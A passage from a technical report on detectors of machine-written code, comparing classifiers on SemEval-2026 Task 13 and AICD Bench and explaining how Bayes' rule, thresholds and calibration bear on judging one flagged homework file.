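The C study shows roughly what one such run can achieve. CodeBERT would still outperform XGBoost given the same number of hours, although on much more expensive hardware, unless a longer search raised XGBoost's score by nearly three points.

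## Results on unseen languages, domains and generators

A fair protocol shows which of two classifiers does better on code like the training data, but a detector in use must also classify other kinds of code. A university that trained one on Python homework may later need to check Java projects, and new generators come out every few months. The largest public test of this is Subtask A of SemEval-2026 Task 13, in which 81 teams tried to tell human code from machine code. Its training files are short algorithmic programs in three languages, and its test files add five more languages and two new domains.

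### What changes between training and test

The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 13 released the test files without labels or language names, so teams had to estimate the make-up of the test set themselves (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026, *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*). Chauhan and Nur estimate that Python makes up 28% of it, compared with 91% of the training set. They put JavaScript at 13%, Java at 12%, C# and PHP at 5% each, C++ at 2% and Go at under 1%. The remaining third mixes code with ordinary text, and they list its language as unknown. It probably includes any C files, since C isn't on their list.

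The new languages matter partly because a cue can change direction from one language to another. Ispas and Nisioi measured the average length of the training files in characters:

| Language | Share of training files | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 91.5% | 442 | 1,027 |
| C++ | 4.7% | 1,943 | 1,254 |
| Java | 3.9% | 2,716 | 1,409 |

In Python, machine-written files are more than twice as long as human ones, but in C++ and Java the human files are longer. Because nine in ten training files are Python, training favors the rule that longer files are machine-written, which gives the wrong answer for a typical Java file. The test files are also longer overall (1,421 characters on average, against 837 in training), so the rule would flag more of them regardless of who wrote them. Any classifier that can measure length, whether a tree ensemble or a transformer, can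 make this mistake.

### Scores on the competition's test set

The table gives scores in percent. They are macro-F1 on the official test set unless the last column notes otherwise.

| Classifier | Source | Validation | Test | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, three measured features | *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* | 64.8 | 63.9 | |
| Decision tree, two comment ratios | same | | 65.6 | 67.4 with two added rules |
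| Classical classifiers on frozen encoder vectors | same | 95.3 to 98.2 | 25.1 to 49.4 | 1,000-file sample |
| Logistic regression, character n-grams | Ispas and Nisioi | | 26.6 | |
| CodeBERT | organisers' baseline | | 30.5 | |
| CodeBERT | G and colleagues | | 35.3 | F1 of the machine class only |
| CodeBERT | Ispas and Nisioi | | 73.7 | 6th of 81 teams |
| Gemma-3-27B, stricter threshold | Skurla and colleagues | | 69.8 | 10th of 81 teams |
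| Qwen3-8B | Berdichevsky and colleagues | 99.1 | 45.0 | |
| Qwen3-32B | same | 98.9 | 73.0 | official entry |
| Qwen2.5-72B | same | 99.6 | 78.9 | |
| UniXcoder, trained to ignore names | Chauhan and Nur | 99.3 | 84.5 | class mix unclear |

Validation scores barely predicted test scores. The three Qwen models, general-purpose language models from Alibaba, scored within 0.7 points of one another on validation but up to 34 points apart on the test. The failure of the 8-billion-parameter version could not have been predicted from validation scores alone.

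How a team trained its classifier mattered more than which kind it chose. CodeBERT scored 30.5 as the organisers' baseline and 73.7 when Ispas and Nisioi trained it from the same pretrained weights. Among classical methods, logistic regression on character sequences scored 26.6, and a decision tree that applies at most two tests to the comments scored 65.6. Scores therefore vary by about 40 points within each kind, while the best classical entry in the table is only 6.3 points behind Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT.

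The classifiers trained on measured features lost almost nothing on the new code. Logistic regression on the two comment ratios and a measure of parsing errors near the end of the file scored 64.8 on validation and 63.9 on the test. With average cyclomatic complexity in place of the parsing errors, the score rose from 53.6 on validation to 63.2 on the test. But these classifiers were already poor on familiar code. A teacher whose students write Python like the training data would get far better results from any of the fine-tuned transformers.

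With the two comment ratios, the choice of classifier made little difference. Logistic regression, a linear SVM, a small random forest, a small neural network and the tree all scored between 60.3 and 65.6. The tree with its two rules, one of which checks for a stray language name at the top of a file, finished in the top 15% of submissions and needs no GPU.

### Scores that measure different things

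G and colleagues' 35.3 is the F1 of the machine class alone, so it is not directly comparable with the organisers' lower score of 30.5 for the same model. Converting it into a macro-F1 requires the share of machine-written files in the test set, which can be estimated from published scores.

A detector that labels every file human has an F1 of 2h / (1 + h) for the human class, where h is the share of human files, and zero for the machine class. Its macro-F1 is therefore

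macro-F1 = h / (1 + h)

Orel and colleagues' *AICD Bench*, which has the same eight test languages in its human-or-machine task, reports a score of 43.83 for a detector that always gives the more common answer. This score implies that about 78% of the files are human-written and 22% are machine-written. G and colleagues' precision of 0.2210 and recall of 0.8789 suggest a similarly low machine-written share in the competition. A detector with those figures wrongly flags about 3.1 human files for every machine-written file in the test set, so at most 24% of the files can be machine-written.

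When 22% of the files were machine-written, G and colleagues' detector flagged 88% of those files and 87% of the human-written ones, so it could not usefully tell them apart. Its macro-F1 would be about 28.5, almost the same as the 28.6 that Orel and colleagues got for CodeBERT on *AICD Bench*.

Chauhan and Nur's precision and recall don't fit this picture, because they imply a test set that is about half machine-written. Skurla and colleagues write that the organisers hadn't released the official labels, so the figures for each class may come from a smaller labelled sample. The share matters a lot for the headline score. Here is the same detector, with the same recall of 0.760 on human code and 0.938 on machine code, on two test sets:

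| Machine-written share | F1, human class | F1, machine class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 22% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

On the second test set, UniXcoder would be slightly behind Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 78.9. A score of 84.5 on the official leaderboard would have put Chauhan and Nur among the top five teams, but they don't mention a rank. The safest reading is that their system is one of several good ones.

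### Training UniXcoder to ignore names

Chauhan and Nur first fine-tuned CodeBERT in the usual way and got a nearly perfect validation score that didn't carry over to the test set. They then switched to UniXcoder and trained it for invariance, so that its output would depend less on names, keywords and other details that differ between languages.

For each training file, the procedure works like this:

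1. A short prefix labels the file as clean code, mixed content or a fragment, depending on how many lines look like code and how many look like ordinary text. It also records whether the file has loops, functions or classes.
2. A second version of the file replaces every name with `ID`, every piece of quoted text with `STR` and every number with `NUM`. The line `total += n` becomes `ID += ID`.
3. A third version has fragments of ordinary text inserted at random, with a probability of 40%, to imitate the mixed files in the test set.
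4. Training hides 15% of the tokens behind a mask, so that the detector can't depend on a few keywords.
5. The encoder processes the versions and gives each one a probability of being machine-written.
6. The loss penalises wrong answers and also disagreement between the versions.

The loss is

L = L_CE + λ × SymKL(p, q_names) + (λ / 2) × SymKL(p, q_text)

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy. The output for the original file is p, the output for the file without names is q_names, and the output for the file with inserted text is q_text. SymKL is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

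SymKL(p, q) = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

It is zero when the two agree. (Some versions halve the sum.) The constant λ sets how much agreement counts.

In an example with λ = 0.5, the detector gives a machine-written file a 0.90 probability of being machine-written. The probability is 0.60 when names are removed and 0.80 when text is inserted. The cross-entropy is −ln(0.90) = 0.11, the first disagreement term is 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 and the second is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, for a total loss of 0.39. Two thirds of the loss comes from the drop in probability after names were removed, even though the detector classified the original correctly. The next weight update will therefore mostly reduce the detector's dependence on names.

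The system classifies a new file by averaging the logits for the three versions. Chauhan and Nur call this a zero-cost ensemble because it needs no further training, but processing three versions takes about three times as much computation as processing one.

The evidence that the extra loss terms help is weak. Without them, macro-F1 on the validation set fell from 99.3 to 98.8. Chauhan and Nur expect a larger effect on unseen languages, which is plausible, but they ran the comparison only on languages seen in training. Their published scores don't separate the effects of the new loss, the new base model, the inserted text and the prefix on the improvement.

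### Balanced languages and a different threshold

Ispas and Nisioi trained three models, each on two of the three training languages, and scored each model on the third. This leave-one-language-out design imitates the competition's test set and let them choose settings without new data.

They also drew equal numbers of files for each language and label, so Python no longer dominated. With 80,000 files per language, half of them human-written, each of the 9,225 human-written Java files would appear about four times. During training they removed comments from 10% of the files, replaced numbers and quoted text with placeholders in 15%, and cut licence headers and import lines from another 10%.

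Their classifier's threshold was based half on the held-out languages and half on 1,000 training files that a simple logistic regression had misclassified. They added a separate threshold for each language, but these can't have been fitted to JavaScript or Go, because the 1,000 files came from training data in three languages.

On a labelled part of the test set, Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT was wrong on 14% of C++ and Java files, 19% of C files and 20% of JavaScript files. CodeT5+ was wrong on 38% of the JavaScript files, even though its overall score was only one point lower. Ispas and Nisioi didn't measure what each step contributed.

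Other teams' results suggest that the threshold was a large part of the problem. Skurla and colleagues gained more than 20 points with Gemma-3-27B by using a stricter threshold. For example, suppose code unlike the training data pushes up all of a detector's scores, so that 22 machine-written files score between 0.99 and 1.00 and 78 human files score between 0.60 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags every file and has a macro-F1 of 18. At 0.985 it makes no errors, because it still ranks every machine-written file above every human one.

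In *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) report an improvement after applying a percentile rule to the outputs of two trained CodeBERT models. Such a rule typically flags a fixed share of files, those with the highest scores, instead of all files above a fixed probability. It works well when the user knows roughly how much of the code is machine-written. Competition teams can get hints about that share from a public leaderboard, but a university has no such source, and the share changes with every assignment.

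Skurla and colleagues also used a sample of test files to choose among training checkpoints, as the rules allowed. Scores from a competition like this one may therefore be somewhat higher than the same detectors would get on a completely unseen collection.

### Answering with a single token

Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tuned generative models without adding a classification head. Their prompt contains the code, a question about whether it is machine-generated, and a fixed one-token answer format, with 0 for human and 1 for machine. They computed the training loss only on the answer token. To classify a file, the system compares the model's scores for the two tokens, so there is no free text to interpret.

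They drew 9,225 files, the size of the smallest group, from each of the six combinations of language and label, for a total of about 55,000 files, or 11% of the training data. They trained for at most one epoch with LoRA and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of what most encoder teams used. They reason that a lightly adjusted model keeps more of its prior general knowledge. They report that longer training raised validation scores and lowered test scores, but give no figures.

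Fine-tuning barely helped the smallest model on the test set:

| Model | Test score before fine-tuning | Test score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.9 | 78.9 |

The 76.0 for Qwen3-32B comes from a different checkpoint, which the team scored after the competition. Berdichevsky and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better, but this rests on only three models from two generations of Qwen. Model size was also a poor predictor of ranking in Skurla and colleagues' tests, where the much smaller CodeBERT did almost as well as Qwen3-32B.

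They also take the scores before fine-tuning as a sign that general-purpose models already encode information useful for the task. This is doubtful for Qwen2.5-72B. On the validation set, it recognised only 3.5% of the machine-written files, because it answered "human" nearly every time. Since 22% of the test files are machine-written, a detector that always answers "human" would score 43.8 on the test, close to the model's 44.9.

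The 72-billion-parameter model classified the 500,000 test files in 4 hours and 10 minutes on two B200 GPUs, or about 33 files a second. That is fast enough for one university's homework, but the hardware is very expensive.

### Four levels of shift in *AICD Bench*

The competition reports a single score for all the test files, so it can't show whether new languages or new domains do more damage. Orel and colleagues designed the human-or-machine task in *AICD Bench* to separate the two. They trained on 500,000 files in Python, Java and C++, all algorithmic, and tested on a million. These are the macro-F1 scores for the whole test:

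| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.73 |
| Always "human" | 43.83 |
| SVM on TF-IDF weights | 43.05 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights | 37.10 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 34.13 |
| RoBERTa | 31.88 |
| ModernBERT | 30.61 |
| CatBoost on TF-IDF weights | 29.40 |
| CodeBERT | 28.64 |
| CodeT5+ | 28.08 |
| UniXcoder | 25.51 |
| SVM, logistic regression or CatBoost with syntax-tree features | 18.02 |

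No trained detector beat random guessing. The six classical setups that used syntax-tree features, alone or with TF-IDF, all scored exactly 18.02. A detector that labels every file machine-written gets this score when 22% of the files are machine-written, since 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 0.18. These classifiers almost certainly gave the same answer for every test file.

This affects one of Orel and colleagues' conclusions. They looked for files that every detector misclassified and found only human-written ones, which they take as a sign that detectors recognise machine code well. But if some detectors label every file machine-written, no machine-written file can be misclassified by all of them, even if the others perform badly.

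The next table shows the average score across all detectors for each combination of domain and language. The last column shows the standard deviation between detectors.

| Domain | Languages | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| seen | unseen | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| unseen | unseen | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| unseen | seen | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Scores fell by 21 points on average in new languages and by 43 in a new domain, and adding a new language to a new domain made no further difference. This fits the cues the detectors used. In unfamiliar domains, comments and explanatory words often made the encoders more likely to classify code as machine-written, and human research code contains many of both.

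Part of the drop may come from the class mix. A detector that labels every file machine-written scores 0.33 on a balanced test set and 0.17 on one with 20% machine-written files. If the research and production code in the benchmark is mostly human-written, an average near 0.20 means the typical detector flagged almost every file as machine-written. The benchmark would be easier to interpret with a separate false positive rate for each of its four parts.

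Orel and colleagues also tested two large language models on a 5% sample of the test data, without training them for the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.15 with a simple prompt and 62.31 with a prompt that listed typical signs of human and machine code and asked it to reason. This is far above the score of every trained detector in the benchmark. The longer prompt lowered Gemma3-27B's score from 58.45 to 54.94.

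### Why a simple classifier can lose less

Orel and colleagues attribute the SVM's lead over the encoders to its simplicity. A flexible model can learn many patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cue is right for 65% of files of any kind, and another is right for 99% of Python contest programs but only 40% of other code. If the training data contain only Python contest programs, they don't show that the second cue fails elsewhere. A classifier that can measure both cues will therefore rely on the second, scoring 99% on validation and 40% on other code. A classifier that can measure only the first scores 65% on both.

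The two comment ratios in the competition worked like the first cue. They mean the same thing in Go as in Python, as long as a parser finds the comments. Dividing by file length also removes the difference in length between human and LLM code, which changes direction between languages.

Orel and colleagues examined which words carried the most weight in the SVM. Machine-written code tended to use names such as `answer`, `output`, `result` and `index`, while human code tended to use shorter ones such as `li`, `nums`, `pos` and `cur`. They argue that such habits don't depend on the programming language. Chauhan and Nur assume the opposite, and their training penalises a detector for relying on names.

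Neither side has tested this directly. Names like `nums` and `answer` are common in contest problems, so the habit of using them may carry over to a new language but not to a new domain. One way to test it would be to train one encoder with names and another without them, then score both on each of the four parts of *AICD Bench*.

The SVM may also have beaten the encoders because it defaulted to "human", the more common class, while they defaulted to the other one. Its score of 43.05 is slightly below the score for always answering "human", and on the two other tasks in *AICD Bench*, the classical models mostly gave the same answer for every file.

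The AUC could distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the class mix. Chauhan and Nur report a test AUC of 0.851, which is good evidence that their UniXcoder learned something that generalizes. Comparable AUCs for the SVM and the two-question tree would show whether the simple models rank files better than the encoders or merely flag fewer files as machine-written.

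### When the transformer is ahead again

Carefully trained transformers beat the simple models on the competition's test set. The three best systems in the table above are all transformers. Their teams balanced the languages, disguised surface details or kept the training short, rather than using the default recipe that produced the organisers' score of 30.5.

The classical methods didn't get the same care. Ispas and Nisioi used logistic regression, which scored 26.6, as a starting point. They describe no language balancing or threshold tuning for it on this task, although both take little effort. Always answering "human" would have scored far higher, so the classifier must have flagged most human files, which a higher threshold might have partly corrected. An XGBoost model with balanced languages, ratio features and a calibrated threshold would be a much better comparison for CodeBERT.

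Transformers also lead when the training data cover the languages in the test. The two other tasks in *AICD Bench* have all nine languages in the training set:

| Task | Random guessing | Best classical method | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 12 classes | 5.69 | 7.78 (CatBoost, syntax trees) | 32.84 (ModernBERT) |
| Human, machine, hybrid or adversarial | 20.34 | 22.45 (CatBoost, TF-IDF) | 61.65 (ModernBERT) |

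The classical baselines were weak, so the gaps are poor evidence of how the encoders would compare with a tuned tree ensemble. On the four-way task, the encoders scored above 71 on files from familiar sources but below 25 on files from new ones, so nearly all of their lead comes from the familiar files. Collecting training files from more languages and more kinds of project is therefore probably a better use of effort than looking for a better encoder.

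### Generators missing from the training data

Every detector will eventually face code from new generators. Orel and colleagues tested attribution on models that were absent from the training data but belonged to known families, such as a new Llama model when the training data contained older ones. The average macro-F1 was 0.149 for familiar generators and 0.046 for new ones. The classical methods scored close to zero on the new generators, and ModernBERT did best on both groups.

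ModernBERT tended to confuse similar sources. It recognised 99.6% of the human files and 81% of the OpenAI files, but the OpenAI class contains only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It attributed about 54% of the files by Google's Gemini models to Gemma, Google's family of open models. It also labelled 48% of the files by StarCoder models as human. Orel and colleagues note that the StarCoder family includes several base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and continue a text in the style of their training data.

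Berdichevsky and colleagues found a similar tendency on the competition's validation set, where all the generators had also appeared in the training data. Their Qwen3-32B detector missed 1.5% of the files written by the base version of Yi-Coder-9B and none by the chat version. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it missed 1.3% of the base version's files and 0.4% of the chat version's. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose instruction-trained version was slightly harder to detect. Most people who ask an AI system for code use a chat model, so a test set with code from many base models may make detection look harder than it is in a classroom.

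Recognizing code from an unseen generator as machine-written may be easier than identifying the generator's family. Orel and colleagues report that fine-tuned models such as CodeT5+ kept an F1 above 80% on unseen generators in *CodeMirage*, a 2025 benchmark with ten generators and ten languages. They suspect from this result that the benchmark is too easy.

Detectors do worse when the generators, languages and sources all change together. The detector that Orel and colleagues built for *CoDet-M4* was nearly perfect on its own test data but scored at most about 72 on the *Droid* collection, which has more languages and many more generators. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from the generators.

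The available results also lag behind the models people use. The newest generators in *AICD Bench* date from 2025, and none of its 77 models are from Anthropic, whose Claude models many programmers use. Barkhordar and Thapa's study included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it compared models only with one another and included no human code, so it can't show whether newer models' code is harder to tell from human code.

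Researchers can simulate the arrival of a new model with existing data. They can train a detector only on code from generators released before a certain date, test it on code from later ones, then move the date forward and repeat. *AICD Bench* lists its generators, which span several years. If performance drops by a similar amount at each step, the drop gives a rough idea of how often a detector needs retraining.

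## From a benchmark score to a judgement about one file

A benchmark score summarizes a detector's results on thousands of files. An instructor with one flagged homework file needs a different number, the probability that a model wrote that file. That probability depends on the detector's error rates and on how common machine-written files are among those the instructor checks.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a share π of the files is machine-written. The detector catches a share r of those (its recall) and wrongly flags a share f of the human-written files (its false positive rate). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged file is machine-written:

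P(machine | flagged) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

On unseen languages and domains, the UniXcoder detector that Chauhan and Nur trained caught 93.8% of machine-written files and flagged 24% of human-written ones. Out of 1,000 files, half of them machine-written, it would flag 469 machine-written files and 120 human-written ones, so about 80% of the flagged files would be machine-written. If only 100 of the 1,000 files were machine-written, it would flag 94 of those and 216 human-written files, so only about 30% of the flagged files would be machine-written.

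The table repeats the calculation for two other detectors. Each cell gives the share of flags that are right.

| Machine-written share | UniXcoder, unfamiliar code (r = 0.938, f = 0.24) | 99.3% recall in both classes (f = 0.007) | Plain-language rule (r = 0.103, f = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| 30% | 63% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 30% | 94% | 92% |
| 1% | 4% | 59% | 51% |

The middle column matches UniXcoder's accuracy on validation files. If one file in a hundred were machine-written, even that nearly perfect detector would be wrong on about four of every ten files it flagged.

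The last column is the rule from *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that flags a file when more than 30% of its lines are ordinary prose. On a balanced test set its accuracy would be only 55%, because it misses nine machine-written files in ten. Yet its flags are far more trustworthy than UniXcoder's. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × r / f

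The ratio r/f is 3.9 for UniXcoder and 103 for the prose rule. The 103 comes from training data, so it may well be lower on other code.

A second detector helps less than this formula predicts. Two independent flags with a ratio of 3.9 each would raise a 10% starting probability to 63%, but detectors trained on similar files tend to make the same mistakes. Orel and colleagues inspected human-written files that every detector in *AICD Bench* had flagged, and found no boilerplate, wordy comments or odd names that would explain the errors.

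If 10% of files are machine-written, fewer than 1% of the files that UniXcoder leaves unflagged would be machine-written, so its result is much more reliable for an unflagged file than for a flagged one.

UniXcoder's published rates need some caution because, as noted earlier, they don't fit its overall accuracy of 0.892. Its published AUC of 0.851 is also very close to the average of the two recalls (0.849), which is what AUC equals when it is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. The published AUC is therefore little help in predicting how the detector would do at a stricter threshold.

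Readers who take rates from a paper should also check which class counts as positive. Suh and colleagues treat human code as positive, so their "true positive rate" is one minus the f used here.

### Estimating the share of machine-written files

For a large group of files, the detector's own flags give an estimate of π:

π = (share of files flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose UniXcoder flags 130 of 400 homework files, or 32.5%. The estimated share of machine-written files is (0.325 − 0.24) / (0.938 − 0.24) = 0.12, or about 49 files, of which the detector caught about 46. So roughly 35% of the 130 flags are right, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. The estimate is valid only if r and f hold for this kind of code.

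In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) applied a fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT to 31 million Python functions on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the functions from US contributors in December 2024 and 11.7% of those from Chinese contributors. Both shares are probably higher now.

They also found that US programmers new to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced for 28%. With UniXcoder's rates, a flagged file would have a 73% chance of being machine-written if it came from a newcomer and 60% if it came from one of the most experienced programmers. That difference comes entirely from the group a person belongs to, which is a poor basis for an accusation.

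### Setting a threshold

Moving the threshold changes r and f together. The default of 0.5 has no special meaning unless someone has checked it. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of machine-written prose, in which the detector GLTR flags 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, Binoculars, flags none at 0.5.

A safer method sets the threshold using only human-written files, so it doesn't require knowing π. The team scores human-written files that weren't used in training and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, so that about 1% of human files score above it. The team then measures recall on machine-written files at that threshold.

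Setting a threshold takes enough human-written files to estimate the false positive rate. For *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector for prose, the researchers used 80,000 human documents and set a threshold only where they expected at least 25 false positives. By that standard, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate needs 2,500 human files, and separate thresholds for five languages need 2,500 in each. Even with 25 expected false positives, the margin of error is about 20%, so the true rate could easily be 0.8% or 1.2%.

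A team can also work backwards from the certainty it wants. If 10% of files are machine-written, the detector catches half of them, and 95% of flags should be right, then f must be at most

0.5 × (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.0029

Checking a rate that low takes about 8,500 human files by the same standard.

Detectors miss many AI-involved files at strict thresholds. *From Tokens to Files* trained several detectors on code by GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two other 2026 models, and tested them on six kinds of AI involvement, from whole files to short insertions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human files, a fine-tuned CodeBERT caught 24% of the AI-involved files on average, UniXcoder 27% and DroidDetect 36%. The paper's own method, which compares how well two versions of a language model predict each token, caught 47%.

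If 10% of files were AI-involved, UniXcoder's 27% detection rate would mean 27 correct flags and nine false ones per thousand files, so 75% of its flags would be right. UniXcoder had a higher AUC than DroidDetect (0.817 against 0.801), but DroidDetect caught more files at this threshold. The two measures can disagree because AUC averages over every threshold, including many that no university would use.

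To test whether such a threshold holds on other code, the same study fixed thresholds on development files and applied them to 19,445 human-written files from repositories created before 2022. The four versions of its method flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of them, below the intended 1%. However, the worst false positive rate for a single language was about ten times the overall rate. People who write in a less common language may face many more false flags, which is a good reason to set a threshold for each language where the data allow it.

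Thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy on the development data worked badly on the test data. Partly AI-written files made up 9% of the development data and 33% of the test data, so the best threshold was different. With the thresholds from the development data, three versions of the method flagged between 5% and 8% of human-written test files. Their accuracy was 72% to 73%, while labelling every file AI-involved would have been 82% accurate.

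*Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* describes testing 99 candidate thresholds to find the one with the highest macro-F1 on held-out languages. This suits a competition scored by macro-F1, but a university has no reason to weigh a missed file and a false accusation the way macro-F1 does.

Commercial detectors often return only a verdict. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested such a product on 5,000 human-written abstracts and counted those it did not label fully human. An instructor can do the same with old homework.

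### Turning scores into probabilities

Applying a threshold only requires the detector to rank files well. Reading a score of 0.8 as "80% likely" also requires calibration, which means about 80% of the files with that score are machine-written.

The score of a detector trained on balanced classes can't be read as the probability that a file is machine-written when the real mix is different. The correction converts the score to odds, multiplies by the real odds that a file is machine-written, and divides by the same odds in the training data. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of human and machine files gives a file a score of 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 10% of real files are machine-written, the real odds are 1 to 9. The training odds are 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.50.

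The first thing to check with a decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier is how many different scores it can produce. A decision tree of depth two has at most four leaves, so it can produce at most four scores. A kNN classifier that takes an unweighted vote among five neighbours can produce six. With so few scores, there may be no threshold with a false positive rate near 1%. One threshold might flag 8% of human-written files and the next might flag none.

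A large forest or a boosted ensemble has many more distinct scores. Teams should not calibrate these scores on files the trees were trained on, because the trees have partly memorised those files. In a random forest, each tree trains on a resample that leaves out about a third of the files, so the team can still calibrate on the training files by scoring each one with only the trees that were not trained on it.

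For boosted trees, Platt scaling is a common choice. It fits a logistic curve to the raw score F:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aF + b)))

The team uses held-out files to choose a and b. Isotonic regression instead fits a rising step function, which is more flexible but needs more data, often a thousand files or more.

Fine-tuned transformers tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling can reduce this by dividing the logits by a constant T, again chosen on held-out files. If the machine logit is 4.6 above the human one, the probability that the file is machine-written is 0.99, and with T = 2 it falls to 0.91. The ranking of files and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Temperature scaling therefore can't fix a detector that gives nearly all unfamiliar files a high score, as Gemma-3-27B apparently did for Skurla and colleagues. Fixing that requires a new threshold or a shift like the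 b in Platt scaling.

Transformer scores also cluster near 0 and 1, where rounding makes many of them exactly equal. It's better to store the difference between the two logits in 32-bit precision and set the threshold on that difference.

### Rare generators in attribution

Accuracy can hide complete failure when one class dominates. The eleven-class CodeBERT reached 88.4% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.086. Chauhan and Nur conclude that it did worse than a detector that always answers "human", which they give a macro-F1 of 0.091. But that figure is 1/11, which would require a perfect F1 on the human class. The correct figure is 0.085, so the two detectors perform about equally.

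Weighting the rare classes raised macro-F1 to 0.345 and cut accuracy to 78.7%. Correctly attributing more machine-written files raises accuracy, so the losses must come from human files. Chauhan and Nur instead write that each lost point of accuracy corresponds to a machine-written file that the detector now attributes correctly. The published figures imply that the weighted detector attributed at least 11% of the human files to some language model, and that at least 45% of the files it attributed to a model were human-written. It is therefore more dangerous for an instructor to use than the unweighted detector, despite its higher macro-F1.

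Bayes' rule applies to each generator separately. BigCode's models wrote 0.4% of the training files. If a classifier recognised 90% of them and gave the BigCode label to 1% of all other files, only 27% of its BigCode labels would be right.

Discarding files to balance the classes can also lower a detector's score. In Skurla and colleagues' experiments, CodeGemma-7B scored a macro-F1 of 0.396 when trained on the original mix of classes and 0.357 when trained on a smaller, balanced set. The smaller CodeGemma-2B lost about five points from the same change. The human class is probably the most varied, and cutting it down removes much of that variety.

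### Code from a generator that isn't on the list

An attribution classifier can only assign labels it has learned. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 even if no class fits. If a file gets a logit of −3 for one generator and −6 for each of four others, the first generator gets a probability of 83%, although the file matches none of them well.

This affects nearly every file a detector would see today. *GoCoMA* (2026) presents a newer attribution system and tests it on LLM-AuthorBench, which covers eight generators, and *CoDet-M4*, which covers five. None of these generators is among the leading models of late 2026. If 40% of files came from unlisted generators, which an attribution classifier cannot name, one with 95% accuracy on its listed generators would be right about at most 57% of all files.

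One remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these" when its highest probability for a file is low. No published test of this on code is as detailed as the one on images in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), which trained a classifier on 17 image generators and held out ten others. It set the confidence threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of the images from known generators. Confidence separated known from unknown generators with an average AUC of 0.90. The hardest images to reject came from further-trained versions of known generators, and the classifier assigned images from three held-out generators to known ones with high confidence.

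Code attribution would probably have the same difficulty with a new release from a known model family. An attribution result is easiest to defend when there is a real reason to limit the candidate models, for example when a company has approved only two and wants to know which one produced a file.

### Code that a person and a model wrote together

Labelling files as either human or AI requires a rule for mixed files, and researchers handle these differently. *From Tokens to Files* counts a file as AI-involved if a model wrote any part of it. In the *Droid* collection, Orel and colleagues give mixed files their own class. They made some of these files by keeping the first 10% to 85% of a human-written file and asking a model to complete it, so a file that is nine tenths machine-written can have the same label as one that is mostly human-written.

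Adding this third class lowered the scores of both kinds of classifier. CatBoost's weighted F1, averaged over six languages, fell from 90.0 with two classes to 78.8 with three. For a fine-tuned ModernBERT, it fell from 99.1 to 93.6.

SemEval's Subtask C used four classes: human, machine, hybrid and adversarial. Skurla and colleagues' best system, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, came 5th of 32 with a macro-F1 of 0.686, compared with 0.481 for the organisers' CodeBERT. On a separate set of *Droid* files, the system did worst on the hybrid class and most often confused the machine and hybrid classes.

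That confusion may be harmless to an instructor who forbids any AI help, but confusing human code with hybrid code is not. On the four-way task in *AICD Bench*, the ModernBERT detector labelled 14.6% of human files hybrid, 7.4% machine-written and 1.3% adversarial. Anyone who treated all three labels as suspicious would flag 23% of the human files.

Short insertions are the hardest case to detect because averaging over a whole file dilutes them. At the threshold that maximised accuracy, the token-comparison method in *From Tokens to Files* detected 89% of the files that a model had rewritten in full, 26% of those where a model had completed code begun by a human, and 13% of those where it had filled gaps.

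The researchers also built versions that score single lines or blocks, which could show an instructor where to look. On the pre-2022 human code, the line version wrongly marked 17% of lines as LLM-written. At that rate, it would highlight about 17 lines in a 100-line program that a student wrote alone.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem of light editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tests two commercial text detectors on scientific abstracts. At every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram flagged about 80% of the abstracts that a model had lightly edited and about 15% of the unedited originals, some of which may contain AI text because they date from 2023 to 2025. At 0.5, GPTZero flagged about half of the light edits and missed 38% of the abstracts that models had rewritten. For a university that allows language models for polishing but not for writing,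 neither detector reliably separates permitted use from prohibited use.

### Errors against people

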